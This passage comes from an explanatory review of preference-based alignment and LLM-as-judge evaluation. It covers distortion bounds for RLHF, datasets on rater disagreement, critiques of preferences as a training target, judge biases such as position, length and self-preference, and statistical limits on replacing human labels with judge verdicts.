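When k is 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time, and D(k) is about 2.5. When k is 1, the same user picks it 73% of the time, and D(k) is about 1.08. Indecisive users make the problem easier because how often they choose each answer shows how strongly they prefer one to the other.

Some loss is unavoidable because very different populations can produce the same votes. Suppose k is 5, and 20% of users value one special letter at 1 and all other letters at 0, while the other 80% value the special letter at 0 and all others at 0.1. The special letter's average value is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. But it wins only about half of its comparisons, because the majority's mild preference against it cancels out the minority's strong preference for it. Comparisons between the other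 letters also split evenly. The votes therefore don't distinguish the special letter from the rest, and a training method can find it only by luck.

The guarantees differ between methods, and also depend on whether training limits how far the model may move from its starting point:

| Method | Distortion with no limit on movement | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible guarantee | D(k), or 2.5 when k = 5 | D(k) |
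| Nash learning | D(k), or 2.5 when k = 5 | D(k) |
| RLHF | Above D(k) and at most D(k)², or 2.5 to 6.4 when k = 5 | Can grow exponentially with k |

Nash learning looks for a model whose answers win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other model within the same distance of the starting model. In the example of the three letters, where each beats one of the others and loses to the other, a model with no limit on that distance would produce each letter a third of the time.

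RLHF does much worse when most comparisons involve an answer that the starting model almost never gives. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the rarer ones between answers that the starting model does give, and can rank these answers wrongly. If the data collector also pairs answers in certain lopsided ways, the possible loss has no upper limit.

With several comparisons per user, a method could in principle do better by tracking which choices came from the same person. But D(k) still applies to any method that avoids answers that lose a majority vote to every rival, and most people would consider it reasonable to avoid them. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) covers guarantees for separate groups, since the average can be good even when a small group loses a lot.

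Arena uses the same formula, so the bounds apply to it too, and its top-ranked model could give users less value on average than a lower-ranked one. Gölz and colleagues are particularly worried that Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often, because uneven pairing can make the loss unlimited. Arena divides each vote's weight by the chance of drawing that pair, which should remove much of this danger. The bounds also describe worst-case populations, and the loss with real users could be far smaller.

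### Who disagrees, and about what

To study real disagreement, researchers need a record of who gave each rating. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including census-representative samples in Britain and the United States. Participants completed a survey about their background and how they wanted chatbots to behave, then rated answers from 21 language models, with an emphasis on personal values and controversial subjects. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what made an answer good, and linked each rating to the participant's profile.

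Only one participant judged each prompt in PRISM, so it can't show directly how two people differ over the same answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a larger dataset, Community Alignment, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. The full dataset has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which makes it easier to learn individual tastes. Participants also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

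The researchers had first surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and picked one of four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama model. The researchers had selected the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. One such scale ran from traditional and religious to secular, and another from emphasizing physical and economic security to emphasizing self-expression.

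People's scores clustered around the middle, but each country had substantial numbers in every direction. The 21 language models tested gave English answers almost entirely on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. The main analysis left out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. This probably makes people look further from the models than they are, because it ignores the times they preferred an ordinary chatbot answer.

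If models all give similar answers, people's choices between those answers can't reveal much about what they want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model never writes the religious reply, no rater can choose it. In the researchers' tests, a set of four answers from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time on average. When they asked the model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

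This made a large difference when the researchers tried to teach models each set of values using the PRISM prompts. Models fine-tuned on PRISM's original answers beat the untrained versions about half the time, no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on deliberately varied answers from a single model won about 70% to 90% of the time. A judge model based on GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied candidates make values easier to learn, but not that people liked the trained models better.

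Raters also disagree about matters that have little to do with culture. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 randomly chosen disagreements from each of two datasets. Raters had split over length, layout, personal taste and refusals, including which of two refusals was better. Raters as a whole tend to favour longer answers, but individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. A length correction like Arena's, which applies a single number to everybody, can't reflect these differences.

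Whether a developer should worry about a disagreement depends on its cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreements to the material, the task or the people, and separates random variation from systematic variation. If two of InstructGPT's raters disagreed because one was careless, averaging over more raters would help, but if they disagreed because one liked brief answers, more raters would only measure the split more precisely. The 73% agreement rate among those raters is compatible with either explanation. Asking people the same question twice, or asking for their reasons, would help distinguish the two. The distinction also matters for tests of judge models, because on a matter of taste there is no single human verdict for the judge to match.

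### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing to aim for, so better data would not be enough. A preference only ranks two options, and a developer who doesn't know the reasons behind it can't tell how it applies to a new case. If a mourner prefers a short letter that mentions God, the next letter should probably mention God too if that was her reason, but should be short if she chose it for its length. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) makes the related complaint that standard training treats deep moral commitments and superficial tastes the same way.

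Some options may also be impossible to rank. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a person choosing between a democracy where she risks severe poverty and a richer country without political freedom. She might reasonably say that neither is better, but that they aren't equally good. A comparison form would still require her to choose, and a reward model would turn her choice into a number.

People's preferences also change, partly in response to the technology meant to satisfy them. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that if success means satisfying expressed preferences, a system that respects people's wishes scores no better than one that reshapes their wishes to suit what it offers. A person may also approve of an answer that later serves them badly.

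Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' last objection concerns adding up the preferences of many people. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories. That is good evidence of what they would enjoy, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot should write the stories, because the stories' original authors have a claim too.

They propose that developers align each system with standards suited to its role. In their account, a good assistant recognises that it may not know what the user wants, and it helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It puts the user's values ahead of passing requests and refuses to harm other people. The people a system affects should negotiate its standards, and some might get extra weight, such as a veto for copyright holders. Where no agreement exists, developers could follow the standards people would hypothetically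 agree to. *Position* (2026) leaves less room for negotiation. It proposes a fixed minimum of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and would let systems adapt to different values only within those limits.

The best-known theoretical defence of adding up preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the AI system's, satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, and that everyone holds the same beliefs about the facts. Suppose also that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. Then its objective must be a weighted sum of individual values:

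$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premises because people who cannot rank some options violate the axioms. But the requirement to respect unanimous preferences is hard to give up, and anyone who rejects the sum needs another way to weigh one person's interests against another's.

Defenders can also reply that many of the faults can be repaired while still relying on preferences. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which favours richer descriptions of people's values, lists several of these repairs. Economists sometimes exclude choices made under the influence of addiction. Others correct choices for known biases, or ask people which of their preferences they would rather not have. The paper also concedes that the richer descriptions are still mostly theoretical, with few working implementations. Most researchers have stayed with preferences so far.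 *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in.

The two sides disagree less in practice than it seems. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences are useful evidence about values, and that a single score works well enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. They also point out that raters in projects like InstructGPT already judge answers by standards such as helpfulness and truthfulness, rather than by what they enjoy. Much of their proposal could therefore use the same kind of data, if developers chose the questions more carefully and did not treat the resulting score as the goal.

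A standard can also solve problems that votes cannot. A rule that a college adviser must tell students about financial aid would protect the low-income students in the Pell Grant example without measuring how much each user cares. But whoever decides which information deserves such a rule would need to learn from low-income students how much the grants matter to them. Standards that people would hypothetically agree to also depend on evidence from people, because a developer can only predict what those standards would be, largely from what people have said and chosen before.

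## Using a language model as the judge

To save time and money, developers often use a language model instead of people to compare or score answers. Researchers call this a judge model. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, spent $77.81 to have two judge models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human scores would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. At one or two per cent of the price, a judge model can be worth using even if it makes mistakes, provided the developer knows roughly how large the mistakes are and which models they favour.

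### From a prompt to a win rate

A judge model is usually an ordinary chatbot with special instructions. *TrustJudge* (2025) gives a typical set. The prompt contains a user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions to act as an impartial judge. It lists qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and creativity, and includes an instruction not to let the order or length of the answers affect the verdict. The model writes a short explanation and ends with a letter in square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. A program then reads the letter.

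In what Zheng and colleagues call pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and decides which is better. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, for instance out of ten. Single-answer grading takes fewer judgments when there are many models, since comparing 20 models on one prompt takes 190 pairwise verdicts but only 20 scores. However, the scores can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift if the developer switches judges. Either kind of prompt can also include a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria with points.

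Judges often change their verdict when the same two answers swap places. A cautious developer therefore runs each comparison twice, once in each order, and counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer both times. Suppose that, in a comparison of a new model with an old one on 100 prompts, the judge picks the new model's answer in both orders on 48 prompts and the old model's on 30, while on the other 22 its verdict depends on the order. Counting those 22 as half a win each gives the new model a win rate of 59%, while leaving them out gives 48/78, or 62%. Choosing the order at random for each prompt needs half as many judgements, and over many prompts the errors favour each model about equally.

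### MT-Bench

Judge models became common after Zheng and colleagues tested them in 2023. The researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and role-play. In one question, a model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better. GPT-4 compared the same answers.

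When neither judge called a tie, GPT-4 agreed with a human rater 85% of the time, and two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. Random guessing would have given 50% agreement. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing.

These averages include some easy comparisons, since one of the six models, LLaMA-13B, had no training as a chatbot. GPT-4's agreement with people ranged from about 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs. The lower figure is probably more relevant to developers, who mostly want to know whether a new version of a model is slightly better than the last.

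When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. The explanation may have pointed out things they had missed, or they may have been persuaded by its fluency. Showing other raters an equally fluent argument for the opposite verdict would help distinguish between these possibilities.

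### Answer order and length

To measure how the order of answers affects a model's verdict, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. When a model's verdict changed with the order, it mostly favoured whichever answer came first. This is a harsh test, because people could not always tell the answers apart either.

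Some newer judges have almost no position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 verdicts. They presented pairs in both orders and measured how far one position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model that picked the same position about 69% of the time.

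Qwen 3 8B also gave almost exactly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test. A developer who checked only for repeatability would have thought it an excellent judge. Swapping the order of the answers exposes the problem and turns most of these errors into ties. The errors then no longer favour either model, but the verdicts give less information about which model is better.

A judge's bias toward longer answers is harder to deal with. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 did so in 9%.

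AlpacaEval is an automatic test in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Its length-controlled version, which Yann Dubois and colleagues published in 2024, uses a calculation to correct the judge's verdicts for length, much as Arena corrects human votes. Like Arena's correction, it can penalize answers that are longer because they are better.

Norman and colleagues think an answer's length now affects judges' verdicts much less. Across all 21 judges, the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the verdict was below 0.011. But they used a single prompt, and a simple correlation can't separate length from quality. If the longer answers in MT-Bench are better on average, an accurate judge should prefer them, and its correlation should be above zero. Repeating the padding test with current judges would be more convincing.

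### Favouring one's own answers

A judge that picks its own answer may be biased, or its answer may be better. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to tell whether the models were biased towards their own answers.

Yang and colleagues tried to separate bias from quality by using pairs of equally good answers. Twenty models answered 100 everyday prompts, such as a request for an easy way to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did not compete, scored every answer out of ten, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equal ones from other models, in both orders. The measure of bias is

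$$\beta=\rho_{\text{own}}-\rho_{\text{others}}$$

Here ρ_own is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders. To measure ρ_others, the researchers take pairs of answers from other models, designate one answer in each pair in advance, and count how often the judge picks it in both orders. Subtracting ρ_others adjusts for judges that rarely give the same verdict in both orders.

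LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with 43% for the designated answers, so its β was 0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19% of pairs, compared with 42%, for a β of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no significant bias. Skill at judging did not prevent bias, since LongCat-Flash-Chat was also the most accurate of the 20 models when one answer was clearly better, picking that answer 87% of the time.

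The definition of equal quality is the weak point. The two scoring models' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 on average, about twice the margin within which answers counted as equal. Three human experts, who grouped answers by quality, agreed with the classification for about 80% of a set of pairs chosen to be difficult. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be real differences in quality.

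The measure also counts shared style as bias. A judge that favours long answers and writes long answers would have a positive β even if it couldn't recognise its own work. The cause matters for explaining the bias, but either way the developer has a judge that overrates its own model.

Yang and colleagues had four of the most biased models judge answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, instead of giving a single verdict. They then picked the answer that won on most of the five criteria. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a single verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

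*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports a more uniform result for medical questions. Eight models ranked their own and one another's answers. Each model, including those whose answers were among the weakest, placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The difference from Yang and colleagues' result may come from the subject, the models or the way of measuring bias. Until someone works out which, developers would do well not to use a model to judge comparisons that include its own answers.

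### What an agreement rate leaves out

Suppose a judge and a rater each call 90% of answers good, but their verdicts have nothing to do with each other. They will both say "good" for 81% of the answers and both say "bad" for 1%, so they agree 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two achieve:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is how often the two agree, and p_e is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If this judge and rater agree 85% of the time, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, and the judge might be missing most of the bad answers. If each had called half the answers good, the same 85% would give a kappa of 0.70.

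On MT-Bench, the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested agreed with people 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. The researchers attribute the gap to chance agreement. That seems to be only part of the explanation, because the agreement rates leave out ties while the kappas appear to include them. GPT-4's original agreement rate with ties included was 66%, which gives a kappa of 0.49 if the chance rate is one third. This is within the range they report. So the kappas are low largely because judges and people disagree about when two answers are equally good.

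Human raters agree with each other only 63% of the time, which is a kappa of about 0.45 by the same calculation. So a judge with a kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench does about as well as another person would. It would be hard for any judge to do much better on questions where people's tastes differ this much.

The ranking of judges also depends on the test. On JudgeBench, where judges assess objective correctness, kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench. A developer who wants one judge for both programming answers and condolence letters needs to test it on both.

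Neither agreement nor kappa shows whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Suppose two judges each match people's verdicts on 90% of answers. If the first judge's mistakes are all bad answers that it accepted, it will report a success rate ten percentage points too high. If the second accepts as many bad answers as it rejects good ones, the success rate it reports will be right. Judge bias is the difference between the average score a judge gives a model and the average that people would give. Developers can partly correct for it by collecting human labels on a sample of answers.

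*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) compared thirteen judges marking the answers of nine models. Judges that had high agreement with people could still give very different scores, and even the best differed from people's scores by up to 5 points. Judges tended to be lenient, but a judge that scores every model too high can still rank them correctly. Smaller judges ranked the models reasonably well, and so did a simple check for whether the answer contained the expected words.

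### Questions the judge cannot answer

GPT-4 did badly at marking maths in the MT-Bench study. It accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, including some to elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. When the researchers had it solve each problem first and then gave it that solution as a reference, it failed in only 3 of the 20.

A judge's own solution is only useful if it is right. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) tested this by collecting human verdicts on whether 1,200 model answers were correct, using questions from MT-Bench and 160 new ones about business and finance. Even the two strongest judges agreed with the human annotators much less on questions that the judges could not answer correctly themselves. Giving a judge its own answer as a reference helped only on questions that it could already answer.

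A judge that can answer most of the questions in a test will still show high overall agreement with people, but its verdicts will be worst on the hardest questions, which may be the ones that distinguish the best models. A weak judge is a particularly poor choice for marking a stronger model, because the stronger model will correctly answer many questions that the judge gets wrong.

Human-written references improved the judges' agreement with the annotators and made the judges less likely to favour their own answers. Part of the gain follows from the study's design, since the annotators saw the same references and had instructions to treat them as correct. If the references are right, a developer wants the judge to rely on them too.

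Reference answers written by models are often wrong. Krumdick and colleagues had to correct many of those in MT-Bench before using them. They also found that GPT-4o did not always follow a wrong reference when judging. In one case, the reference mixed up two kinds of retirement product, and GPT-4o pointed out the error and correctly accepted an answer that contradicted the reference. But a judge that does this might sometimes overrule correct references too.

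A person has to write a reference answer only once for each question, and a judge can then use it to grade any number of models. In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember earlier events, a judge that saw a reference for each question matched human verdicts on 92.67% of 300 answers. A reference is much less help in judging a condolence letter, because a good letter may have little in common with the reference.

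### Law as a test of expert judgment

Experts can recognise a good legal answer, but their standards are hard to write down as an answer key. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. When another model marked the answers, its marks differed substantially from those of the examining committee, which included experienced members of the chamber. This was only one exam, and newer models have since overtaken the ones used, so the result is weak evidence of how well current models judge.

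*BenGER* (2026) compared a judge model's marks with those of human reviewers on 15 model-written solutions in German law. The judge's marks had a correlation of 0.64 with the average human mark, and its kappa for pass or fail was 0.40. Other judge models were stricter or more lenient, so the number of passing solutions changed, but the ranking of the systems stayed largely the same. A judge like this might be good enough to choose between two legal assistants, but relying on it to decide whether either was good enough to use would be risky.

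### When several verdicts are reasonable

Researchers usually test a judge by asking several raters about each item, combining their choices into a single label, and counting how often the judge matches it. This assumes that each item has one correct verdict, but a rater asked whether a comment is toxic may think that both "yes" and "no" are defensible. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that forcing raters to pick one answer can make a worse judge appear to be the best.

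Suppose 60 of 100 comments are clear cases and raters think either verdict is reasonable for the other 40. When forced to choose, the raters call all 40 harmless. Two judges rate the same comments:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 60 clear comments | 58 | 48 |
| Verdict on the 40 borderline comments | Toxic | Harmless |
| Matches with the raters' labels | 58 | 88 |
| Verdicts that raters would call unreasonable | 2 | 12 |

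A developer who picked the judge that agrees with the raters most often would choose judge B, although it makes six times as many real mistakes. B agrees more often only because it happens to decide doubtful cases the way the raters do.

Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of selecting a judge from five commercial models that rated the toxicity of online comments. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable verdicts. They suggest asking raters to mark every verdict they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" would be reasonable.

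Letting raters declare a tie between two answers doesn't fully solve the problem. A rater comparing two letters of condolence may think each would suit different mourners without thinking the letters equally good.

### When a judge can replace raters

Human raters make mistakes and disagree with one another, so it would be unfair to expect a judge to match them perfectly. A developer wants to know whether the judge would do about as well as one more rater. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test of this, which needs at least three raters and usually between 50 and 100 items.

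1. Set one rater aside. For each item, check whether the judge or that rater agrees better with the remaining raters.

2. Calculate ρ_judge, the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and ρ_rater, the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Items on which they do equally well count towards both.

3. Test whether the data give strong evidence that

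$$\rho_{\text{judge}}>\rho_{\text{rater}}-\varepsilon$$

4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge may replace the raters if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is than the people it replaces. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Suppose that on 100 items, the judge does better than an expert on 15, the expert does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_rater is 0.85. Subtracting 0.2 lowers the expert's figure to 0.65, and the judge wins. A judge can therefore pass even if it is slightly worse than the people it replaces, which seems reasonable for a routine comparison of two chatbots but less so for a medical diagnosis.

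The researchers tried the test on ten datasets with six models of the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation. On nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. In identifying what restaurant reviews said about things like food and service, GPT-4o matched the majority's verdict 90% of the time and won against nine of the ten raters.

Results could vary within a single task in ways that one overall result would have hidden. On photographs of skin lesions, the models that could process images passed on colour but had trouble judging asymmetry and border irregularity. In a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other nine qualities.

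The one dataset on which no model passed came from MT-Bench, the study that had made judge models popular. The dataset had only three raters, who agreed with each other 66% of the time. Such disagreement makes it hard to show that any judge is good enough, so the result doesn't mean the judges were worse than the raters. More raters and items might have changed the result, as might a newer judge.

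The test also favors judges that agree with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with a fixed set of verdicts, a judge that always gave the majority's verdict would get the best possible score. Such a judge would always side with the well-off applicants who don't want to read about Pell Grants, because they are the majority. The researchers suggest a modified test for cases where minority opinions matter.

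Judge models are easiest to justify when the task has a reliable reference answer, or when the developer wants to rank models that differ clearly and would otherwise have used one or two raters per item. But that justification depends entirely on human labels. MT-Bench needed 58 people, the alternative annotator test needs at least three, and Yang and colleagues used three experts to check a method designed to work without human labels.

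A developer may need new labels when the kind of answer changes, even if the subject stays the same. *BenGER* used a version of the alternative annotator test that compares the judge with a single expert. The judge passed the test on legal solutions written by people but failed it on those written by models. Both samples were small, but a developer who had checked the judge only on human work would not have known that it might fail on the model-written answers it was meant to mark.

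## How many human labels a judge model can save

A developer who needs new human labels whenever the kind of answer changes will want to collect as few as possible. Judge verdicts are cheap, so one plan is to have people label a few hundred answers, have a judge model assess many more, and combine the results. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) showed in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, it can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

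### Judge bias and agreement

Suppose people would call each answer either good or bad, and the developer wants to know b, the share they would call good. This is the model's true score. The judge's true positive rate, p, is the share of good answers that it calls good, and its true negative rate, q, is the share of bad answers that it calls bad. The judge inflates the score when it accepts bad answers and lowers it when it rejects good ones, so the judge bias is

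$$\mathrm{JB}=(1-q)(1-b)-(1-p)\,b$$

The agreement rate is bp + (1 − b)q.

For example, suppose b is 0.8, p is 0.85 and q is 0.6. Out of 1,000 answers, the judge wrongly rejects 120 good ones and wrongly accepts 80 bad ones. It agrees with people 80% of the time and gives a score of 76%, four points too low.

The two kinds of error largely cancel out here, but that isn't guaranteed. If a judge agrees with people on a share r of answers and all its errors go the same way, it can overstate or understate a model's score by as much as 1 − r. At GPT-4's 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a model with a true score of 60% could get 45% while a model with a true score of 40% gets 55%. Only models more than 30 points apart are sure to be ranked correctly. Leading models often differ by a few points, and guaranteeing their order would take an agreement rate above 99%.

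That is the worst case, but something similar can happen when the models being assessed are better than the judge. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and a developer uses its answers as the answer key. Models A and B both get the same 80 right, but A also gets 5 of the other 20 right and B gets 10. A matches the judge on 95 questions, including 15 that A and the judge both get wrong, while B matches it on 90. The key therefore ranks A above B, although B is better.

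Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They used the answers of Llama-3 70B, which was 79% accurate, to mark the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024, and the resulting ranking was badly out of order. Random errors did far less harm. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, kept the ranking almost intact. A judge's agreement rate therefore doesn't reliably show whether it will rank models correctly.

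### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

The developer can estimate the judge's bias from a random sample of answers that people have also labelled, and then subtract it. This is called prediction-powered inference, a method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. The estimate of b is

$$\hat b=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde s_i+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j-\tilde s_j\right)$$

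Here s is 1 if a person approves the answer and 0 otherwise, and s̃ is the same for the judge. The first term is the judge's average score on the N answers that have no human label. The second is the average of the human score minus the judge's score on the n labelled answers. Suppose the judge approves 76% of a very large unlabelled set, while on the labelled answers people approve 81% and the judge approves 78%. The estimate is 76% plus 3 points, or 79%.

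This estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes it noisy. In the example with b = 0.8, the gap between human and judge has a variance of 0.198 across answers, compared with 0.160 for the human verdicts. So 1,000 human labels combined with the judge in this way give only as precise an estimate as about 806 human labels used alone.

The solution is to give the judge less weight. The developer starts from the average human verdict and adds a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's average on the large set and its average on the labelled answers. The best λ in this example is about 0.39, which lowers the human figure from 81% to 80.2%, whereas adding the full difference would lower it to 79%. With the best λ, the judge can't make the estimate worse.

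How much the judge helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the human and judge scores. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, n human labels are worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2},\qquad \rho^2=\frac{b(1-b)(p+q-1)^2}{m(1-m)}$$

where m is the share of answers that the judge approves. In the example, m is 0.76 and ρ² is about 0.18, so 1,000 human labels are worth about 1,216. The margin of error shrinks from 2.5 percentage points to 2.2. Dorner and colleagues prove that no other unbiased method can do better if people label a random sample of answers and the method uses only the two sets of verdicts.

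A high agreement rate does not guarantee any saving. In the earlier example of 82% agreement by chance alone, ρ is 0, so the developer needs as many human labels as it would without the judge.

### Judging a better model

Dorner and colleagues' main theorem states that if a judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than b, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of each human label. The theorem treats b as a measure of the model's ability and the agreement rate as a measure of the judge's. That comparison makes sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing one.

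Suppose a model gives 950 good answers and 50 bad ones, and the judge also makes 50 mistakes. The most useful judge of this kind rejects all 50 bad answers and 50 good ones, so every answer it approves is good and half of those it rejects are bad. The human verdicts have a variance of 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.0475. Once the judge's verdicts are known, the only uncertainty is about the 10% of answers that it rejected, which leaves a variance of 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. The developer therefore needs about 53% as many human labels as without the judge.

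Other ways of distributing the 50 mistakes are less useful. For example, a judge that approved every answer would make all 50 mistakes on bad answers and provide no information. When the judge and the model are equally accurate and the judge's mistakes are distributed in the most useful way, each human label is worth 2b labels, which approaches two as the model's accuracy approaches 100%. The full proof uses calculus to check the other combinations of b, p and q.

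The saving is even smaller if the model being evaluated correctly answers every yes-or-no question that the judge does, and some others too. A judge that is at least 50% accurate can then make 1,000 human labels worth at most 1,125.

In tests on MMLU with leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, a judge could almost never double the value of human labels, even at best. Some judges fell short even though they were stronger than the model they judged. The exception was when the model being judged was Llama-2-7B, which was much weaker than the judges. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's verdicts from 2023 nearly doubled the value of human labels for some of the six models, but did not fully double it for any. Earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed rarely found a gain above 50%.

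All these judges are now well out of date, but the theorem depends on how good the judge is relative to the model being tested, so the limit stays the same if both improve together. A developer testing the strongest model available has no stronger model to use as a judge.

### When the savings can be larger

The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model it evaluates. If it makes ε times as many mistakes, where ε is less than 1, it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 2/ε. A judge that makes one-fifth as many mistakes could therefore, in principle, cut that number to a tenth. This helps developers who want to test a small, cheap model with a much larger one.

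Judging can also be easier than answering. A judge with a reliable reference answer may mark a finance question it could not answer itself, so its agreement rate could exceed even a very strong model's score. A developer with plenty of training data could also build a specialised judge.

Using the judge's confidence instead of a simple yes or no helps a little. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B gave to each answer. Savings rose for every model, but the gain for Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge, was still less than double. Treating each of the 57 subjects separately did not help much either. When Claude judged GPT-4, the gain was more than double in only six subjects.

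The theorem often does not apply to open-ended comparisons, because the judge's agreement rate with people can exceed the model's true win rate. When two models are evenly matched, for example, each wins about 50% of the time, while a judge might agree with people 80% of the time. The general limit of 1/(1 − ρ²) still holds. If the judge errs equally often in both directions in this evenly matched case, ρ is 2r − 1, where r is the agreement rate. Each human label is then worth at most 1.56 labels at 80% agreement and 1.96 at 85%.

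Disagreement between people also limits how high r can go. By the earlier estimate, a judge that always picked the more popular answer would agree with an individual InstructGPT rater about 84% of the time. If the models were evenly matched, each human label combined with this judge would be worth at most 1.86 labels without it, saving slightly less than half the labeling work.

Actual savings on preference data can be much smaller. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested several methods on 5,360 human comparisons, with 100 to 500 human labels at a time. It reports that the weighted form of prediction-powered inference reduced the error only slightly, because the language model's preferences correlated only weakly with people's. A method that first identified the comparisons where the model and people were likely to agree did considerably better.

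### Using the judge's error rates

Another way to correct a judge comes from medicine, where researchers use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. If the developer knows p and q, the true score follows from the share m that the judge approves:

$$b=\frac{m+q-1}{p+q-1}$$

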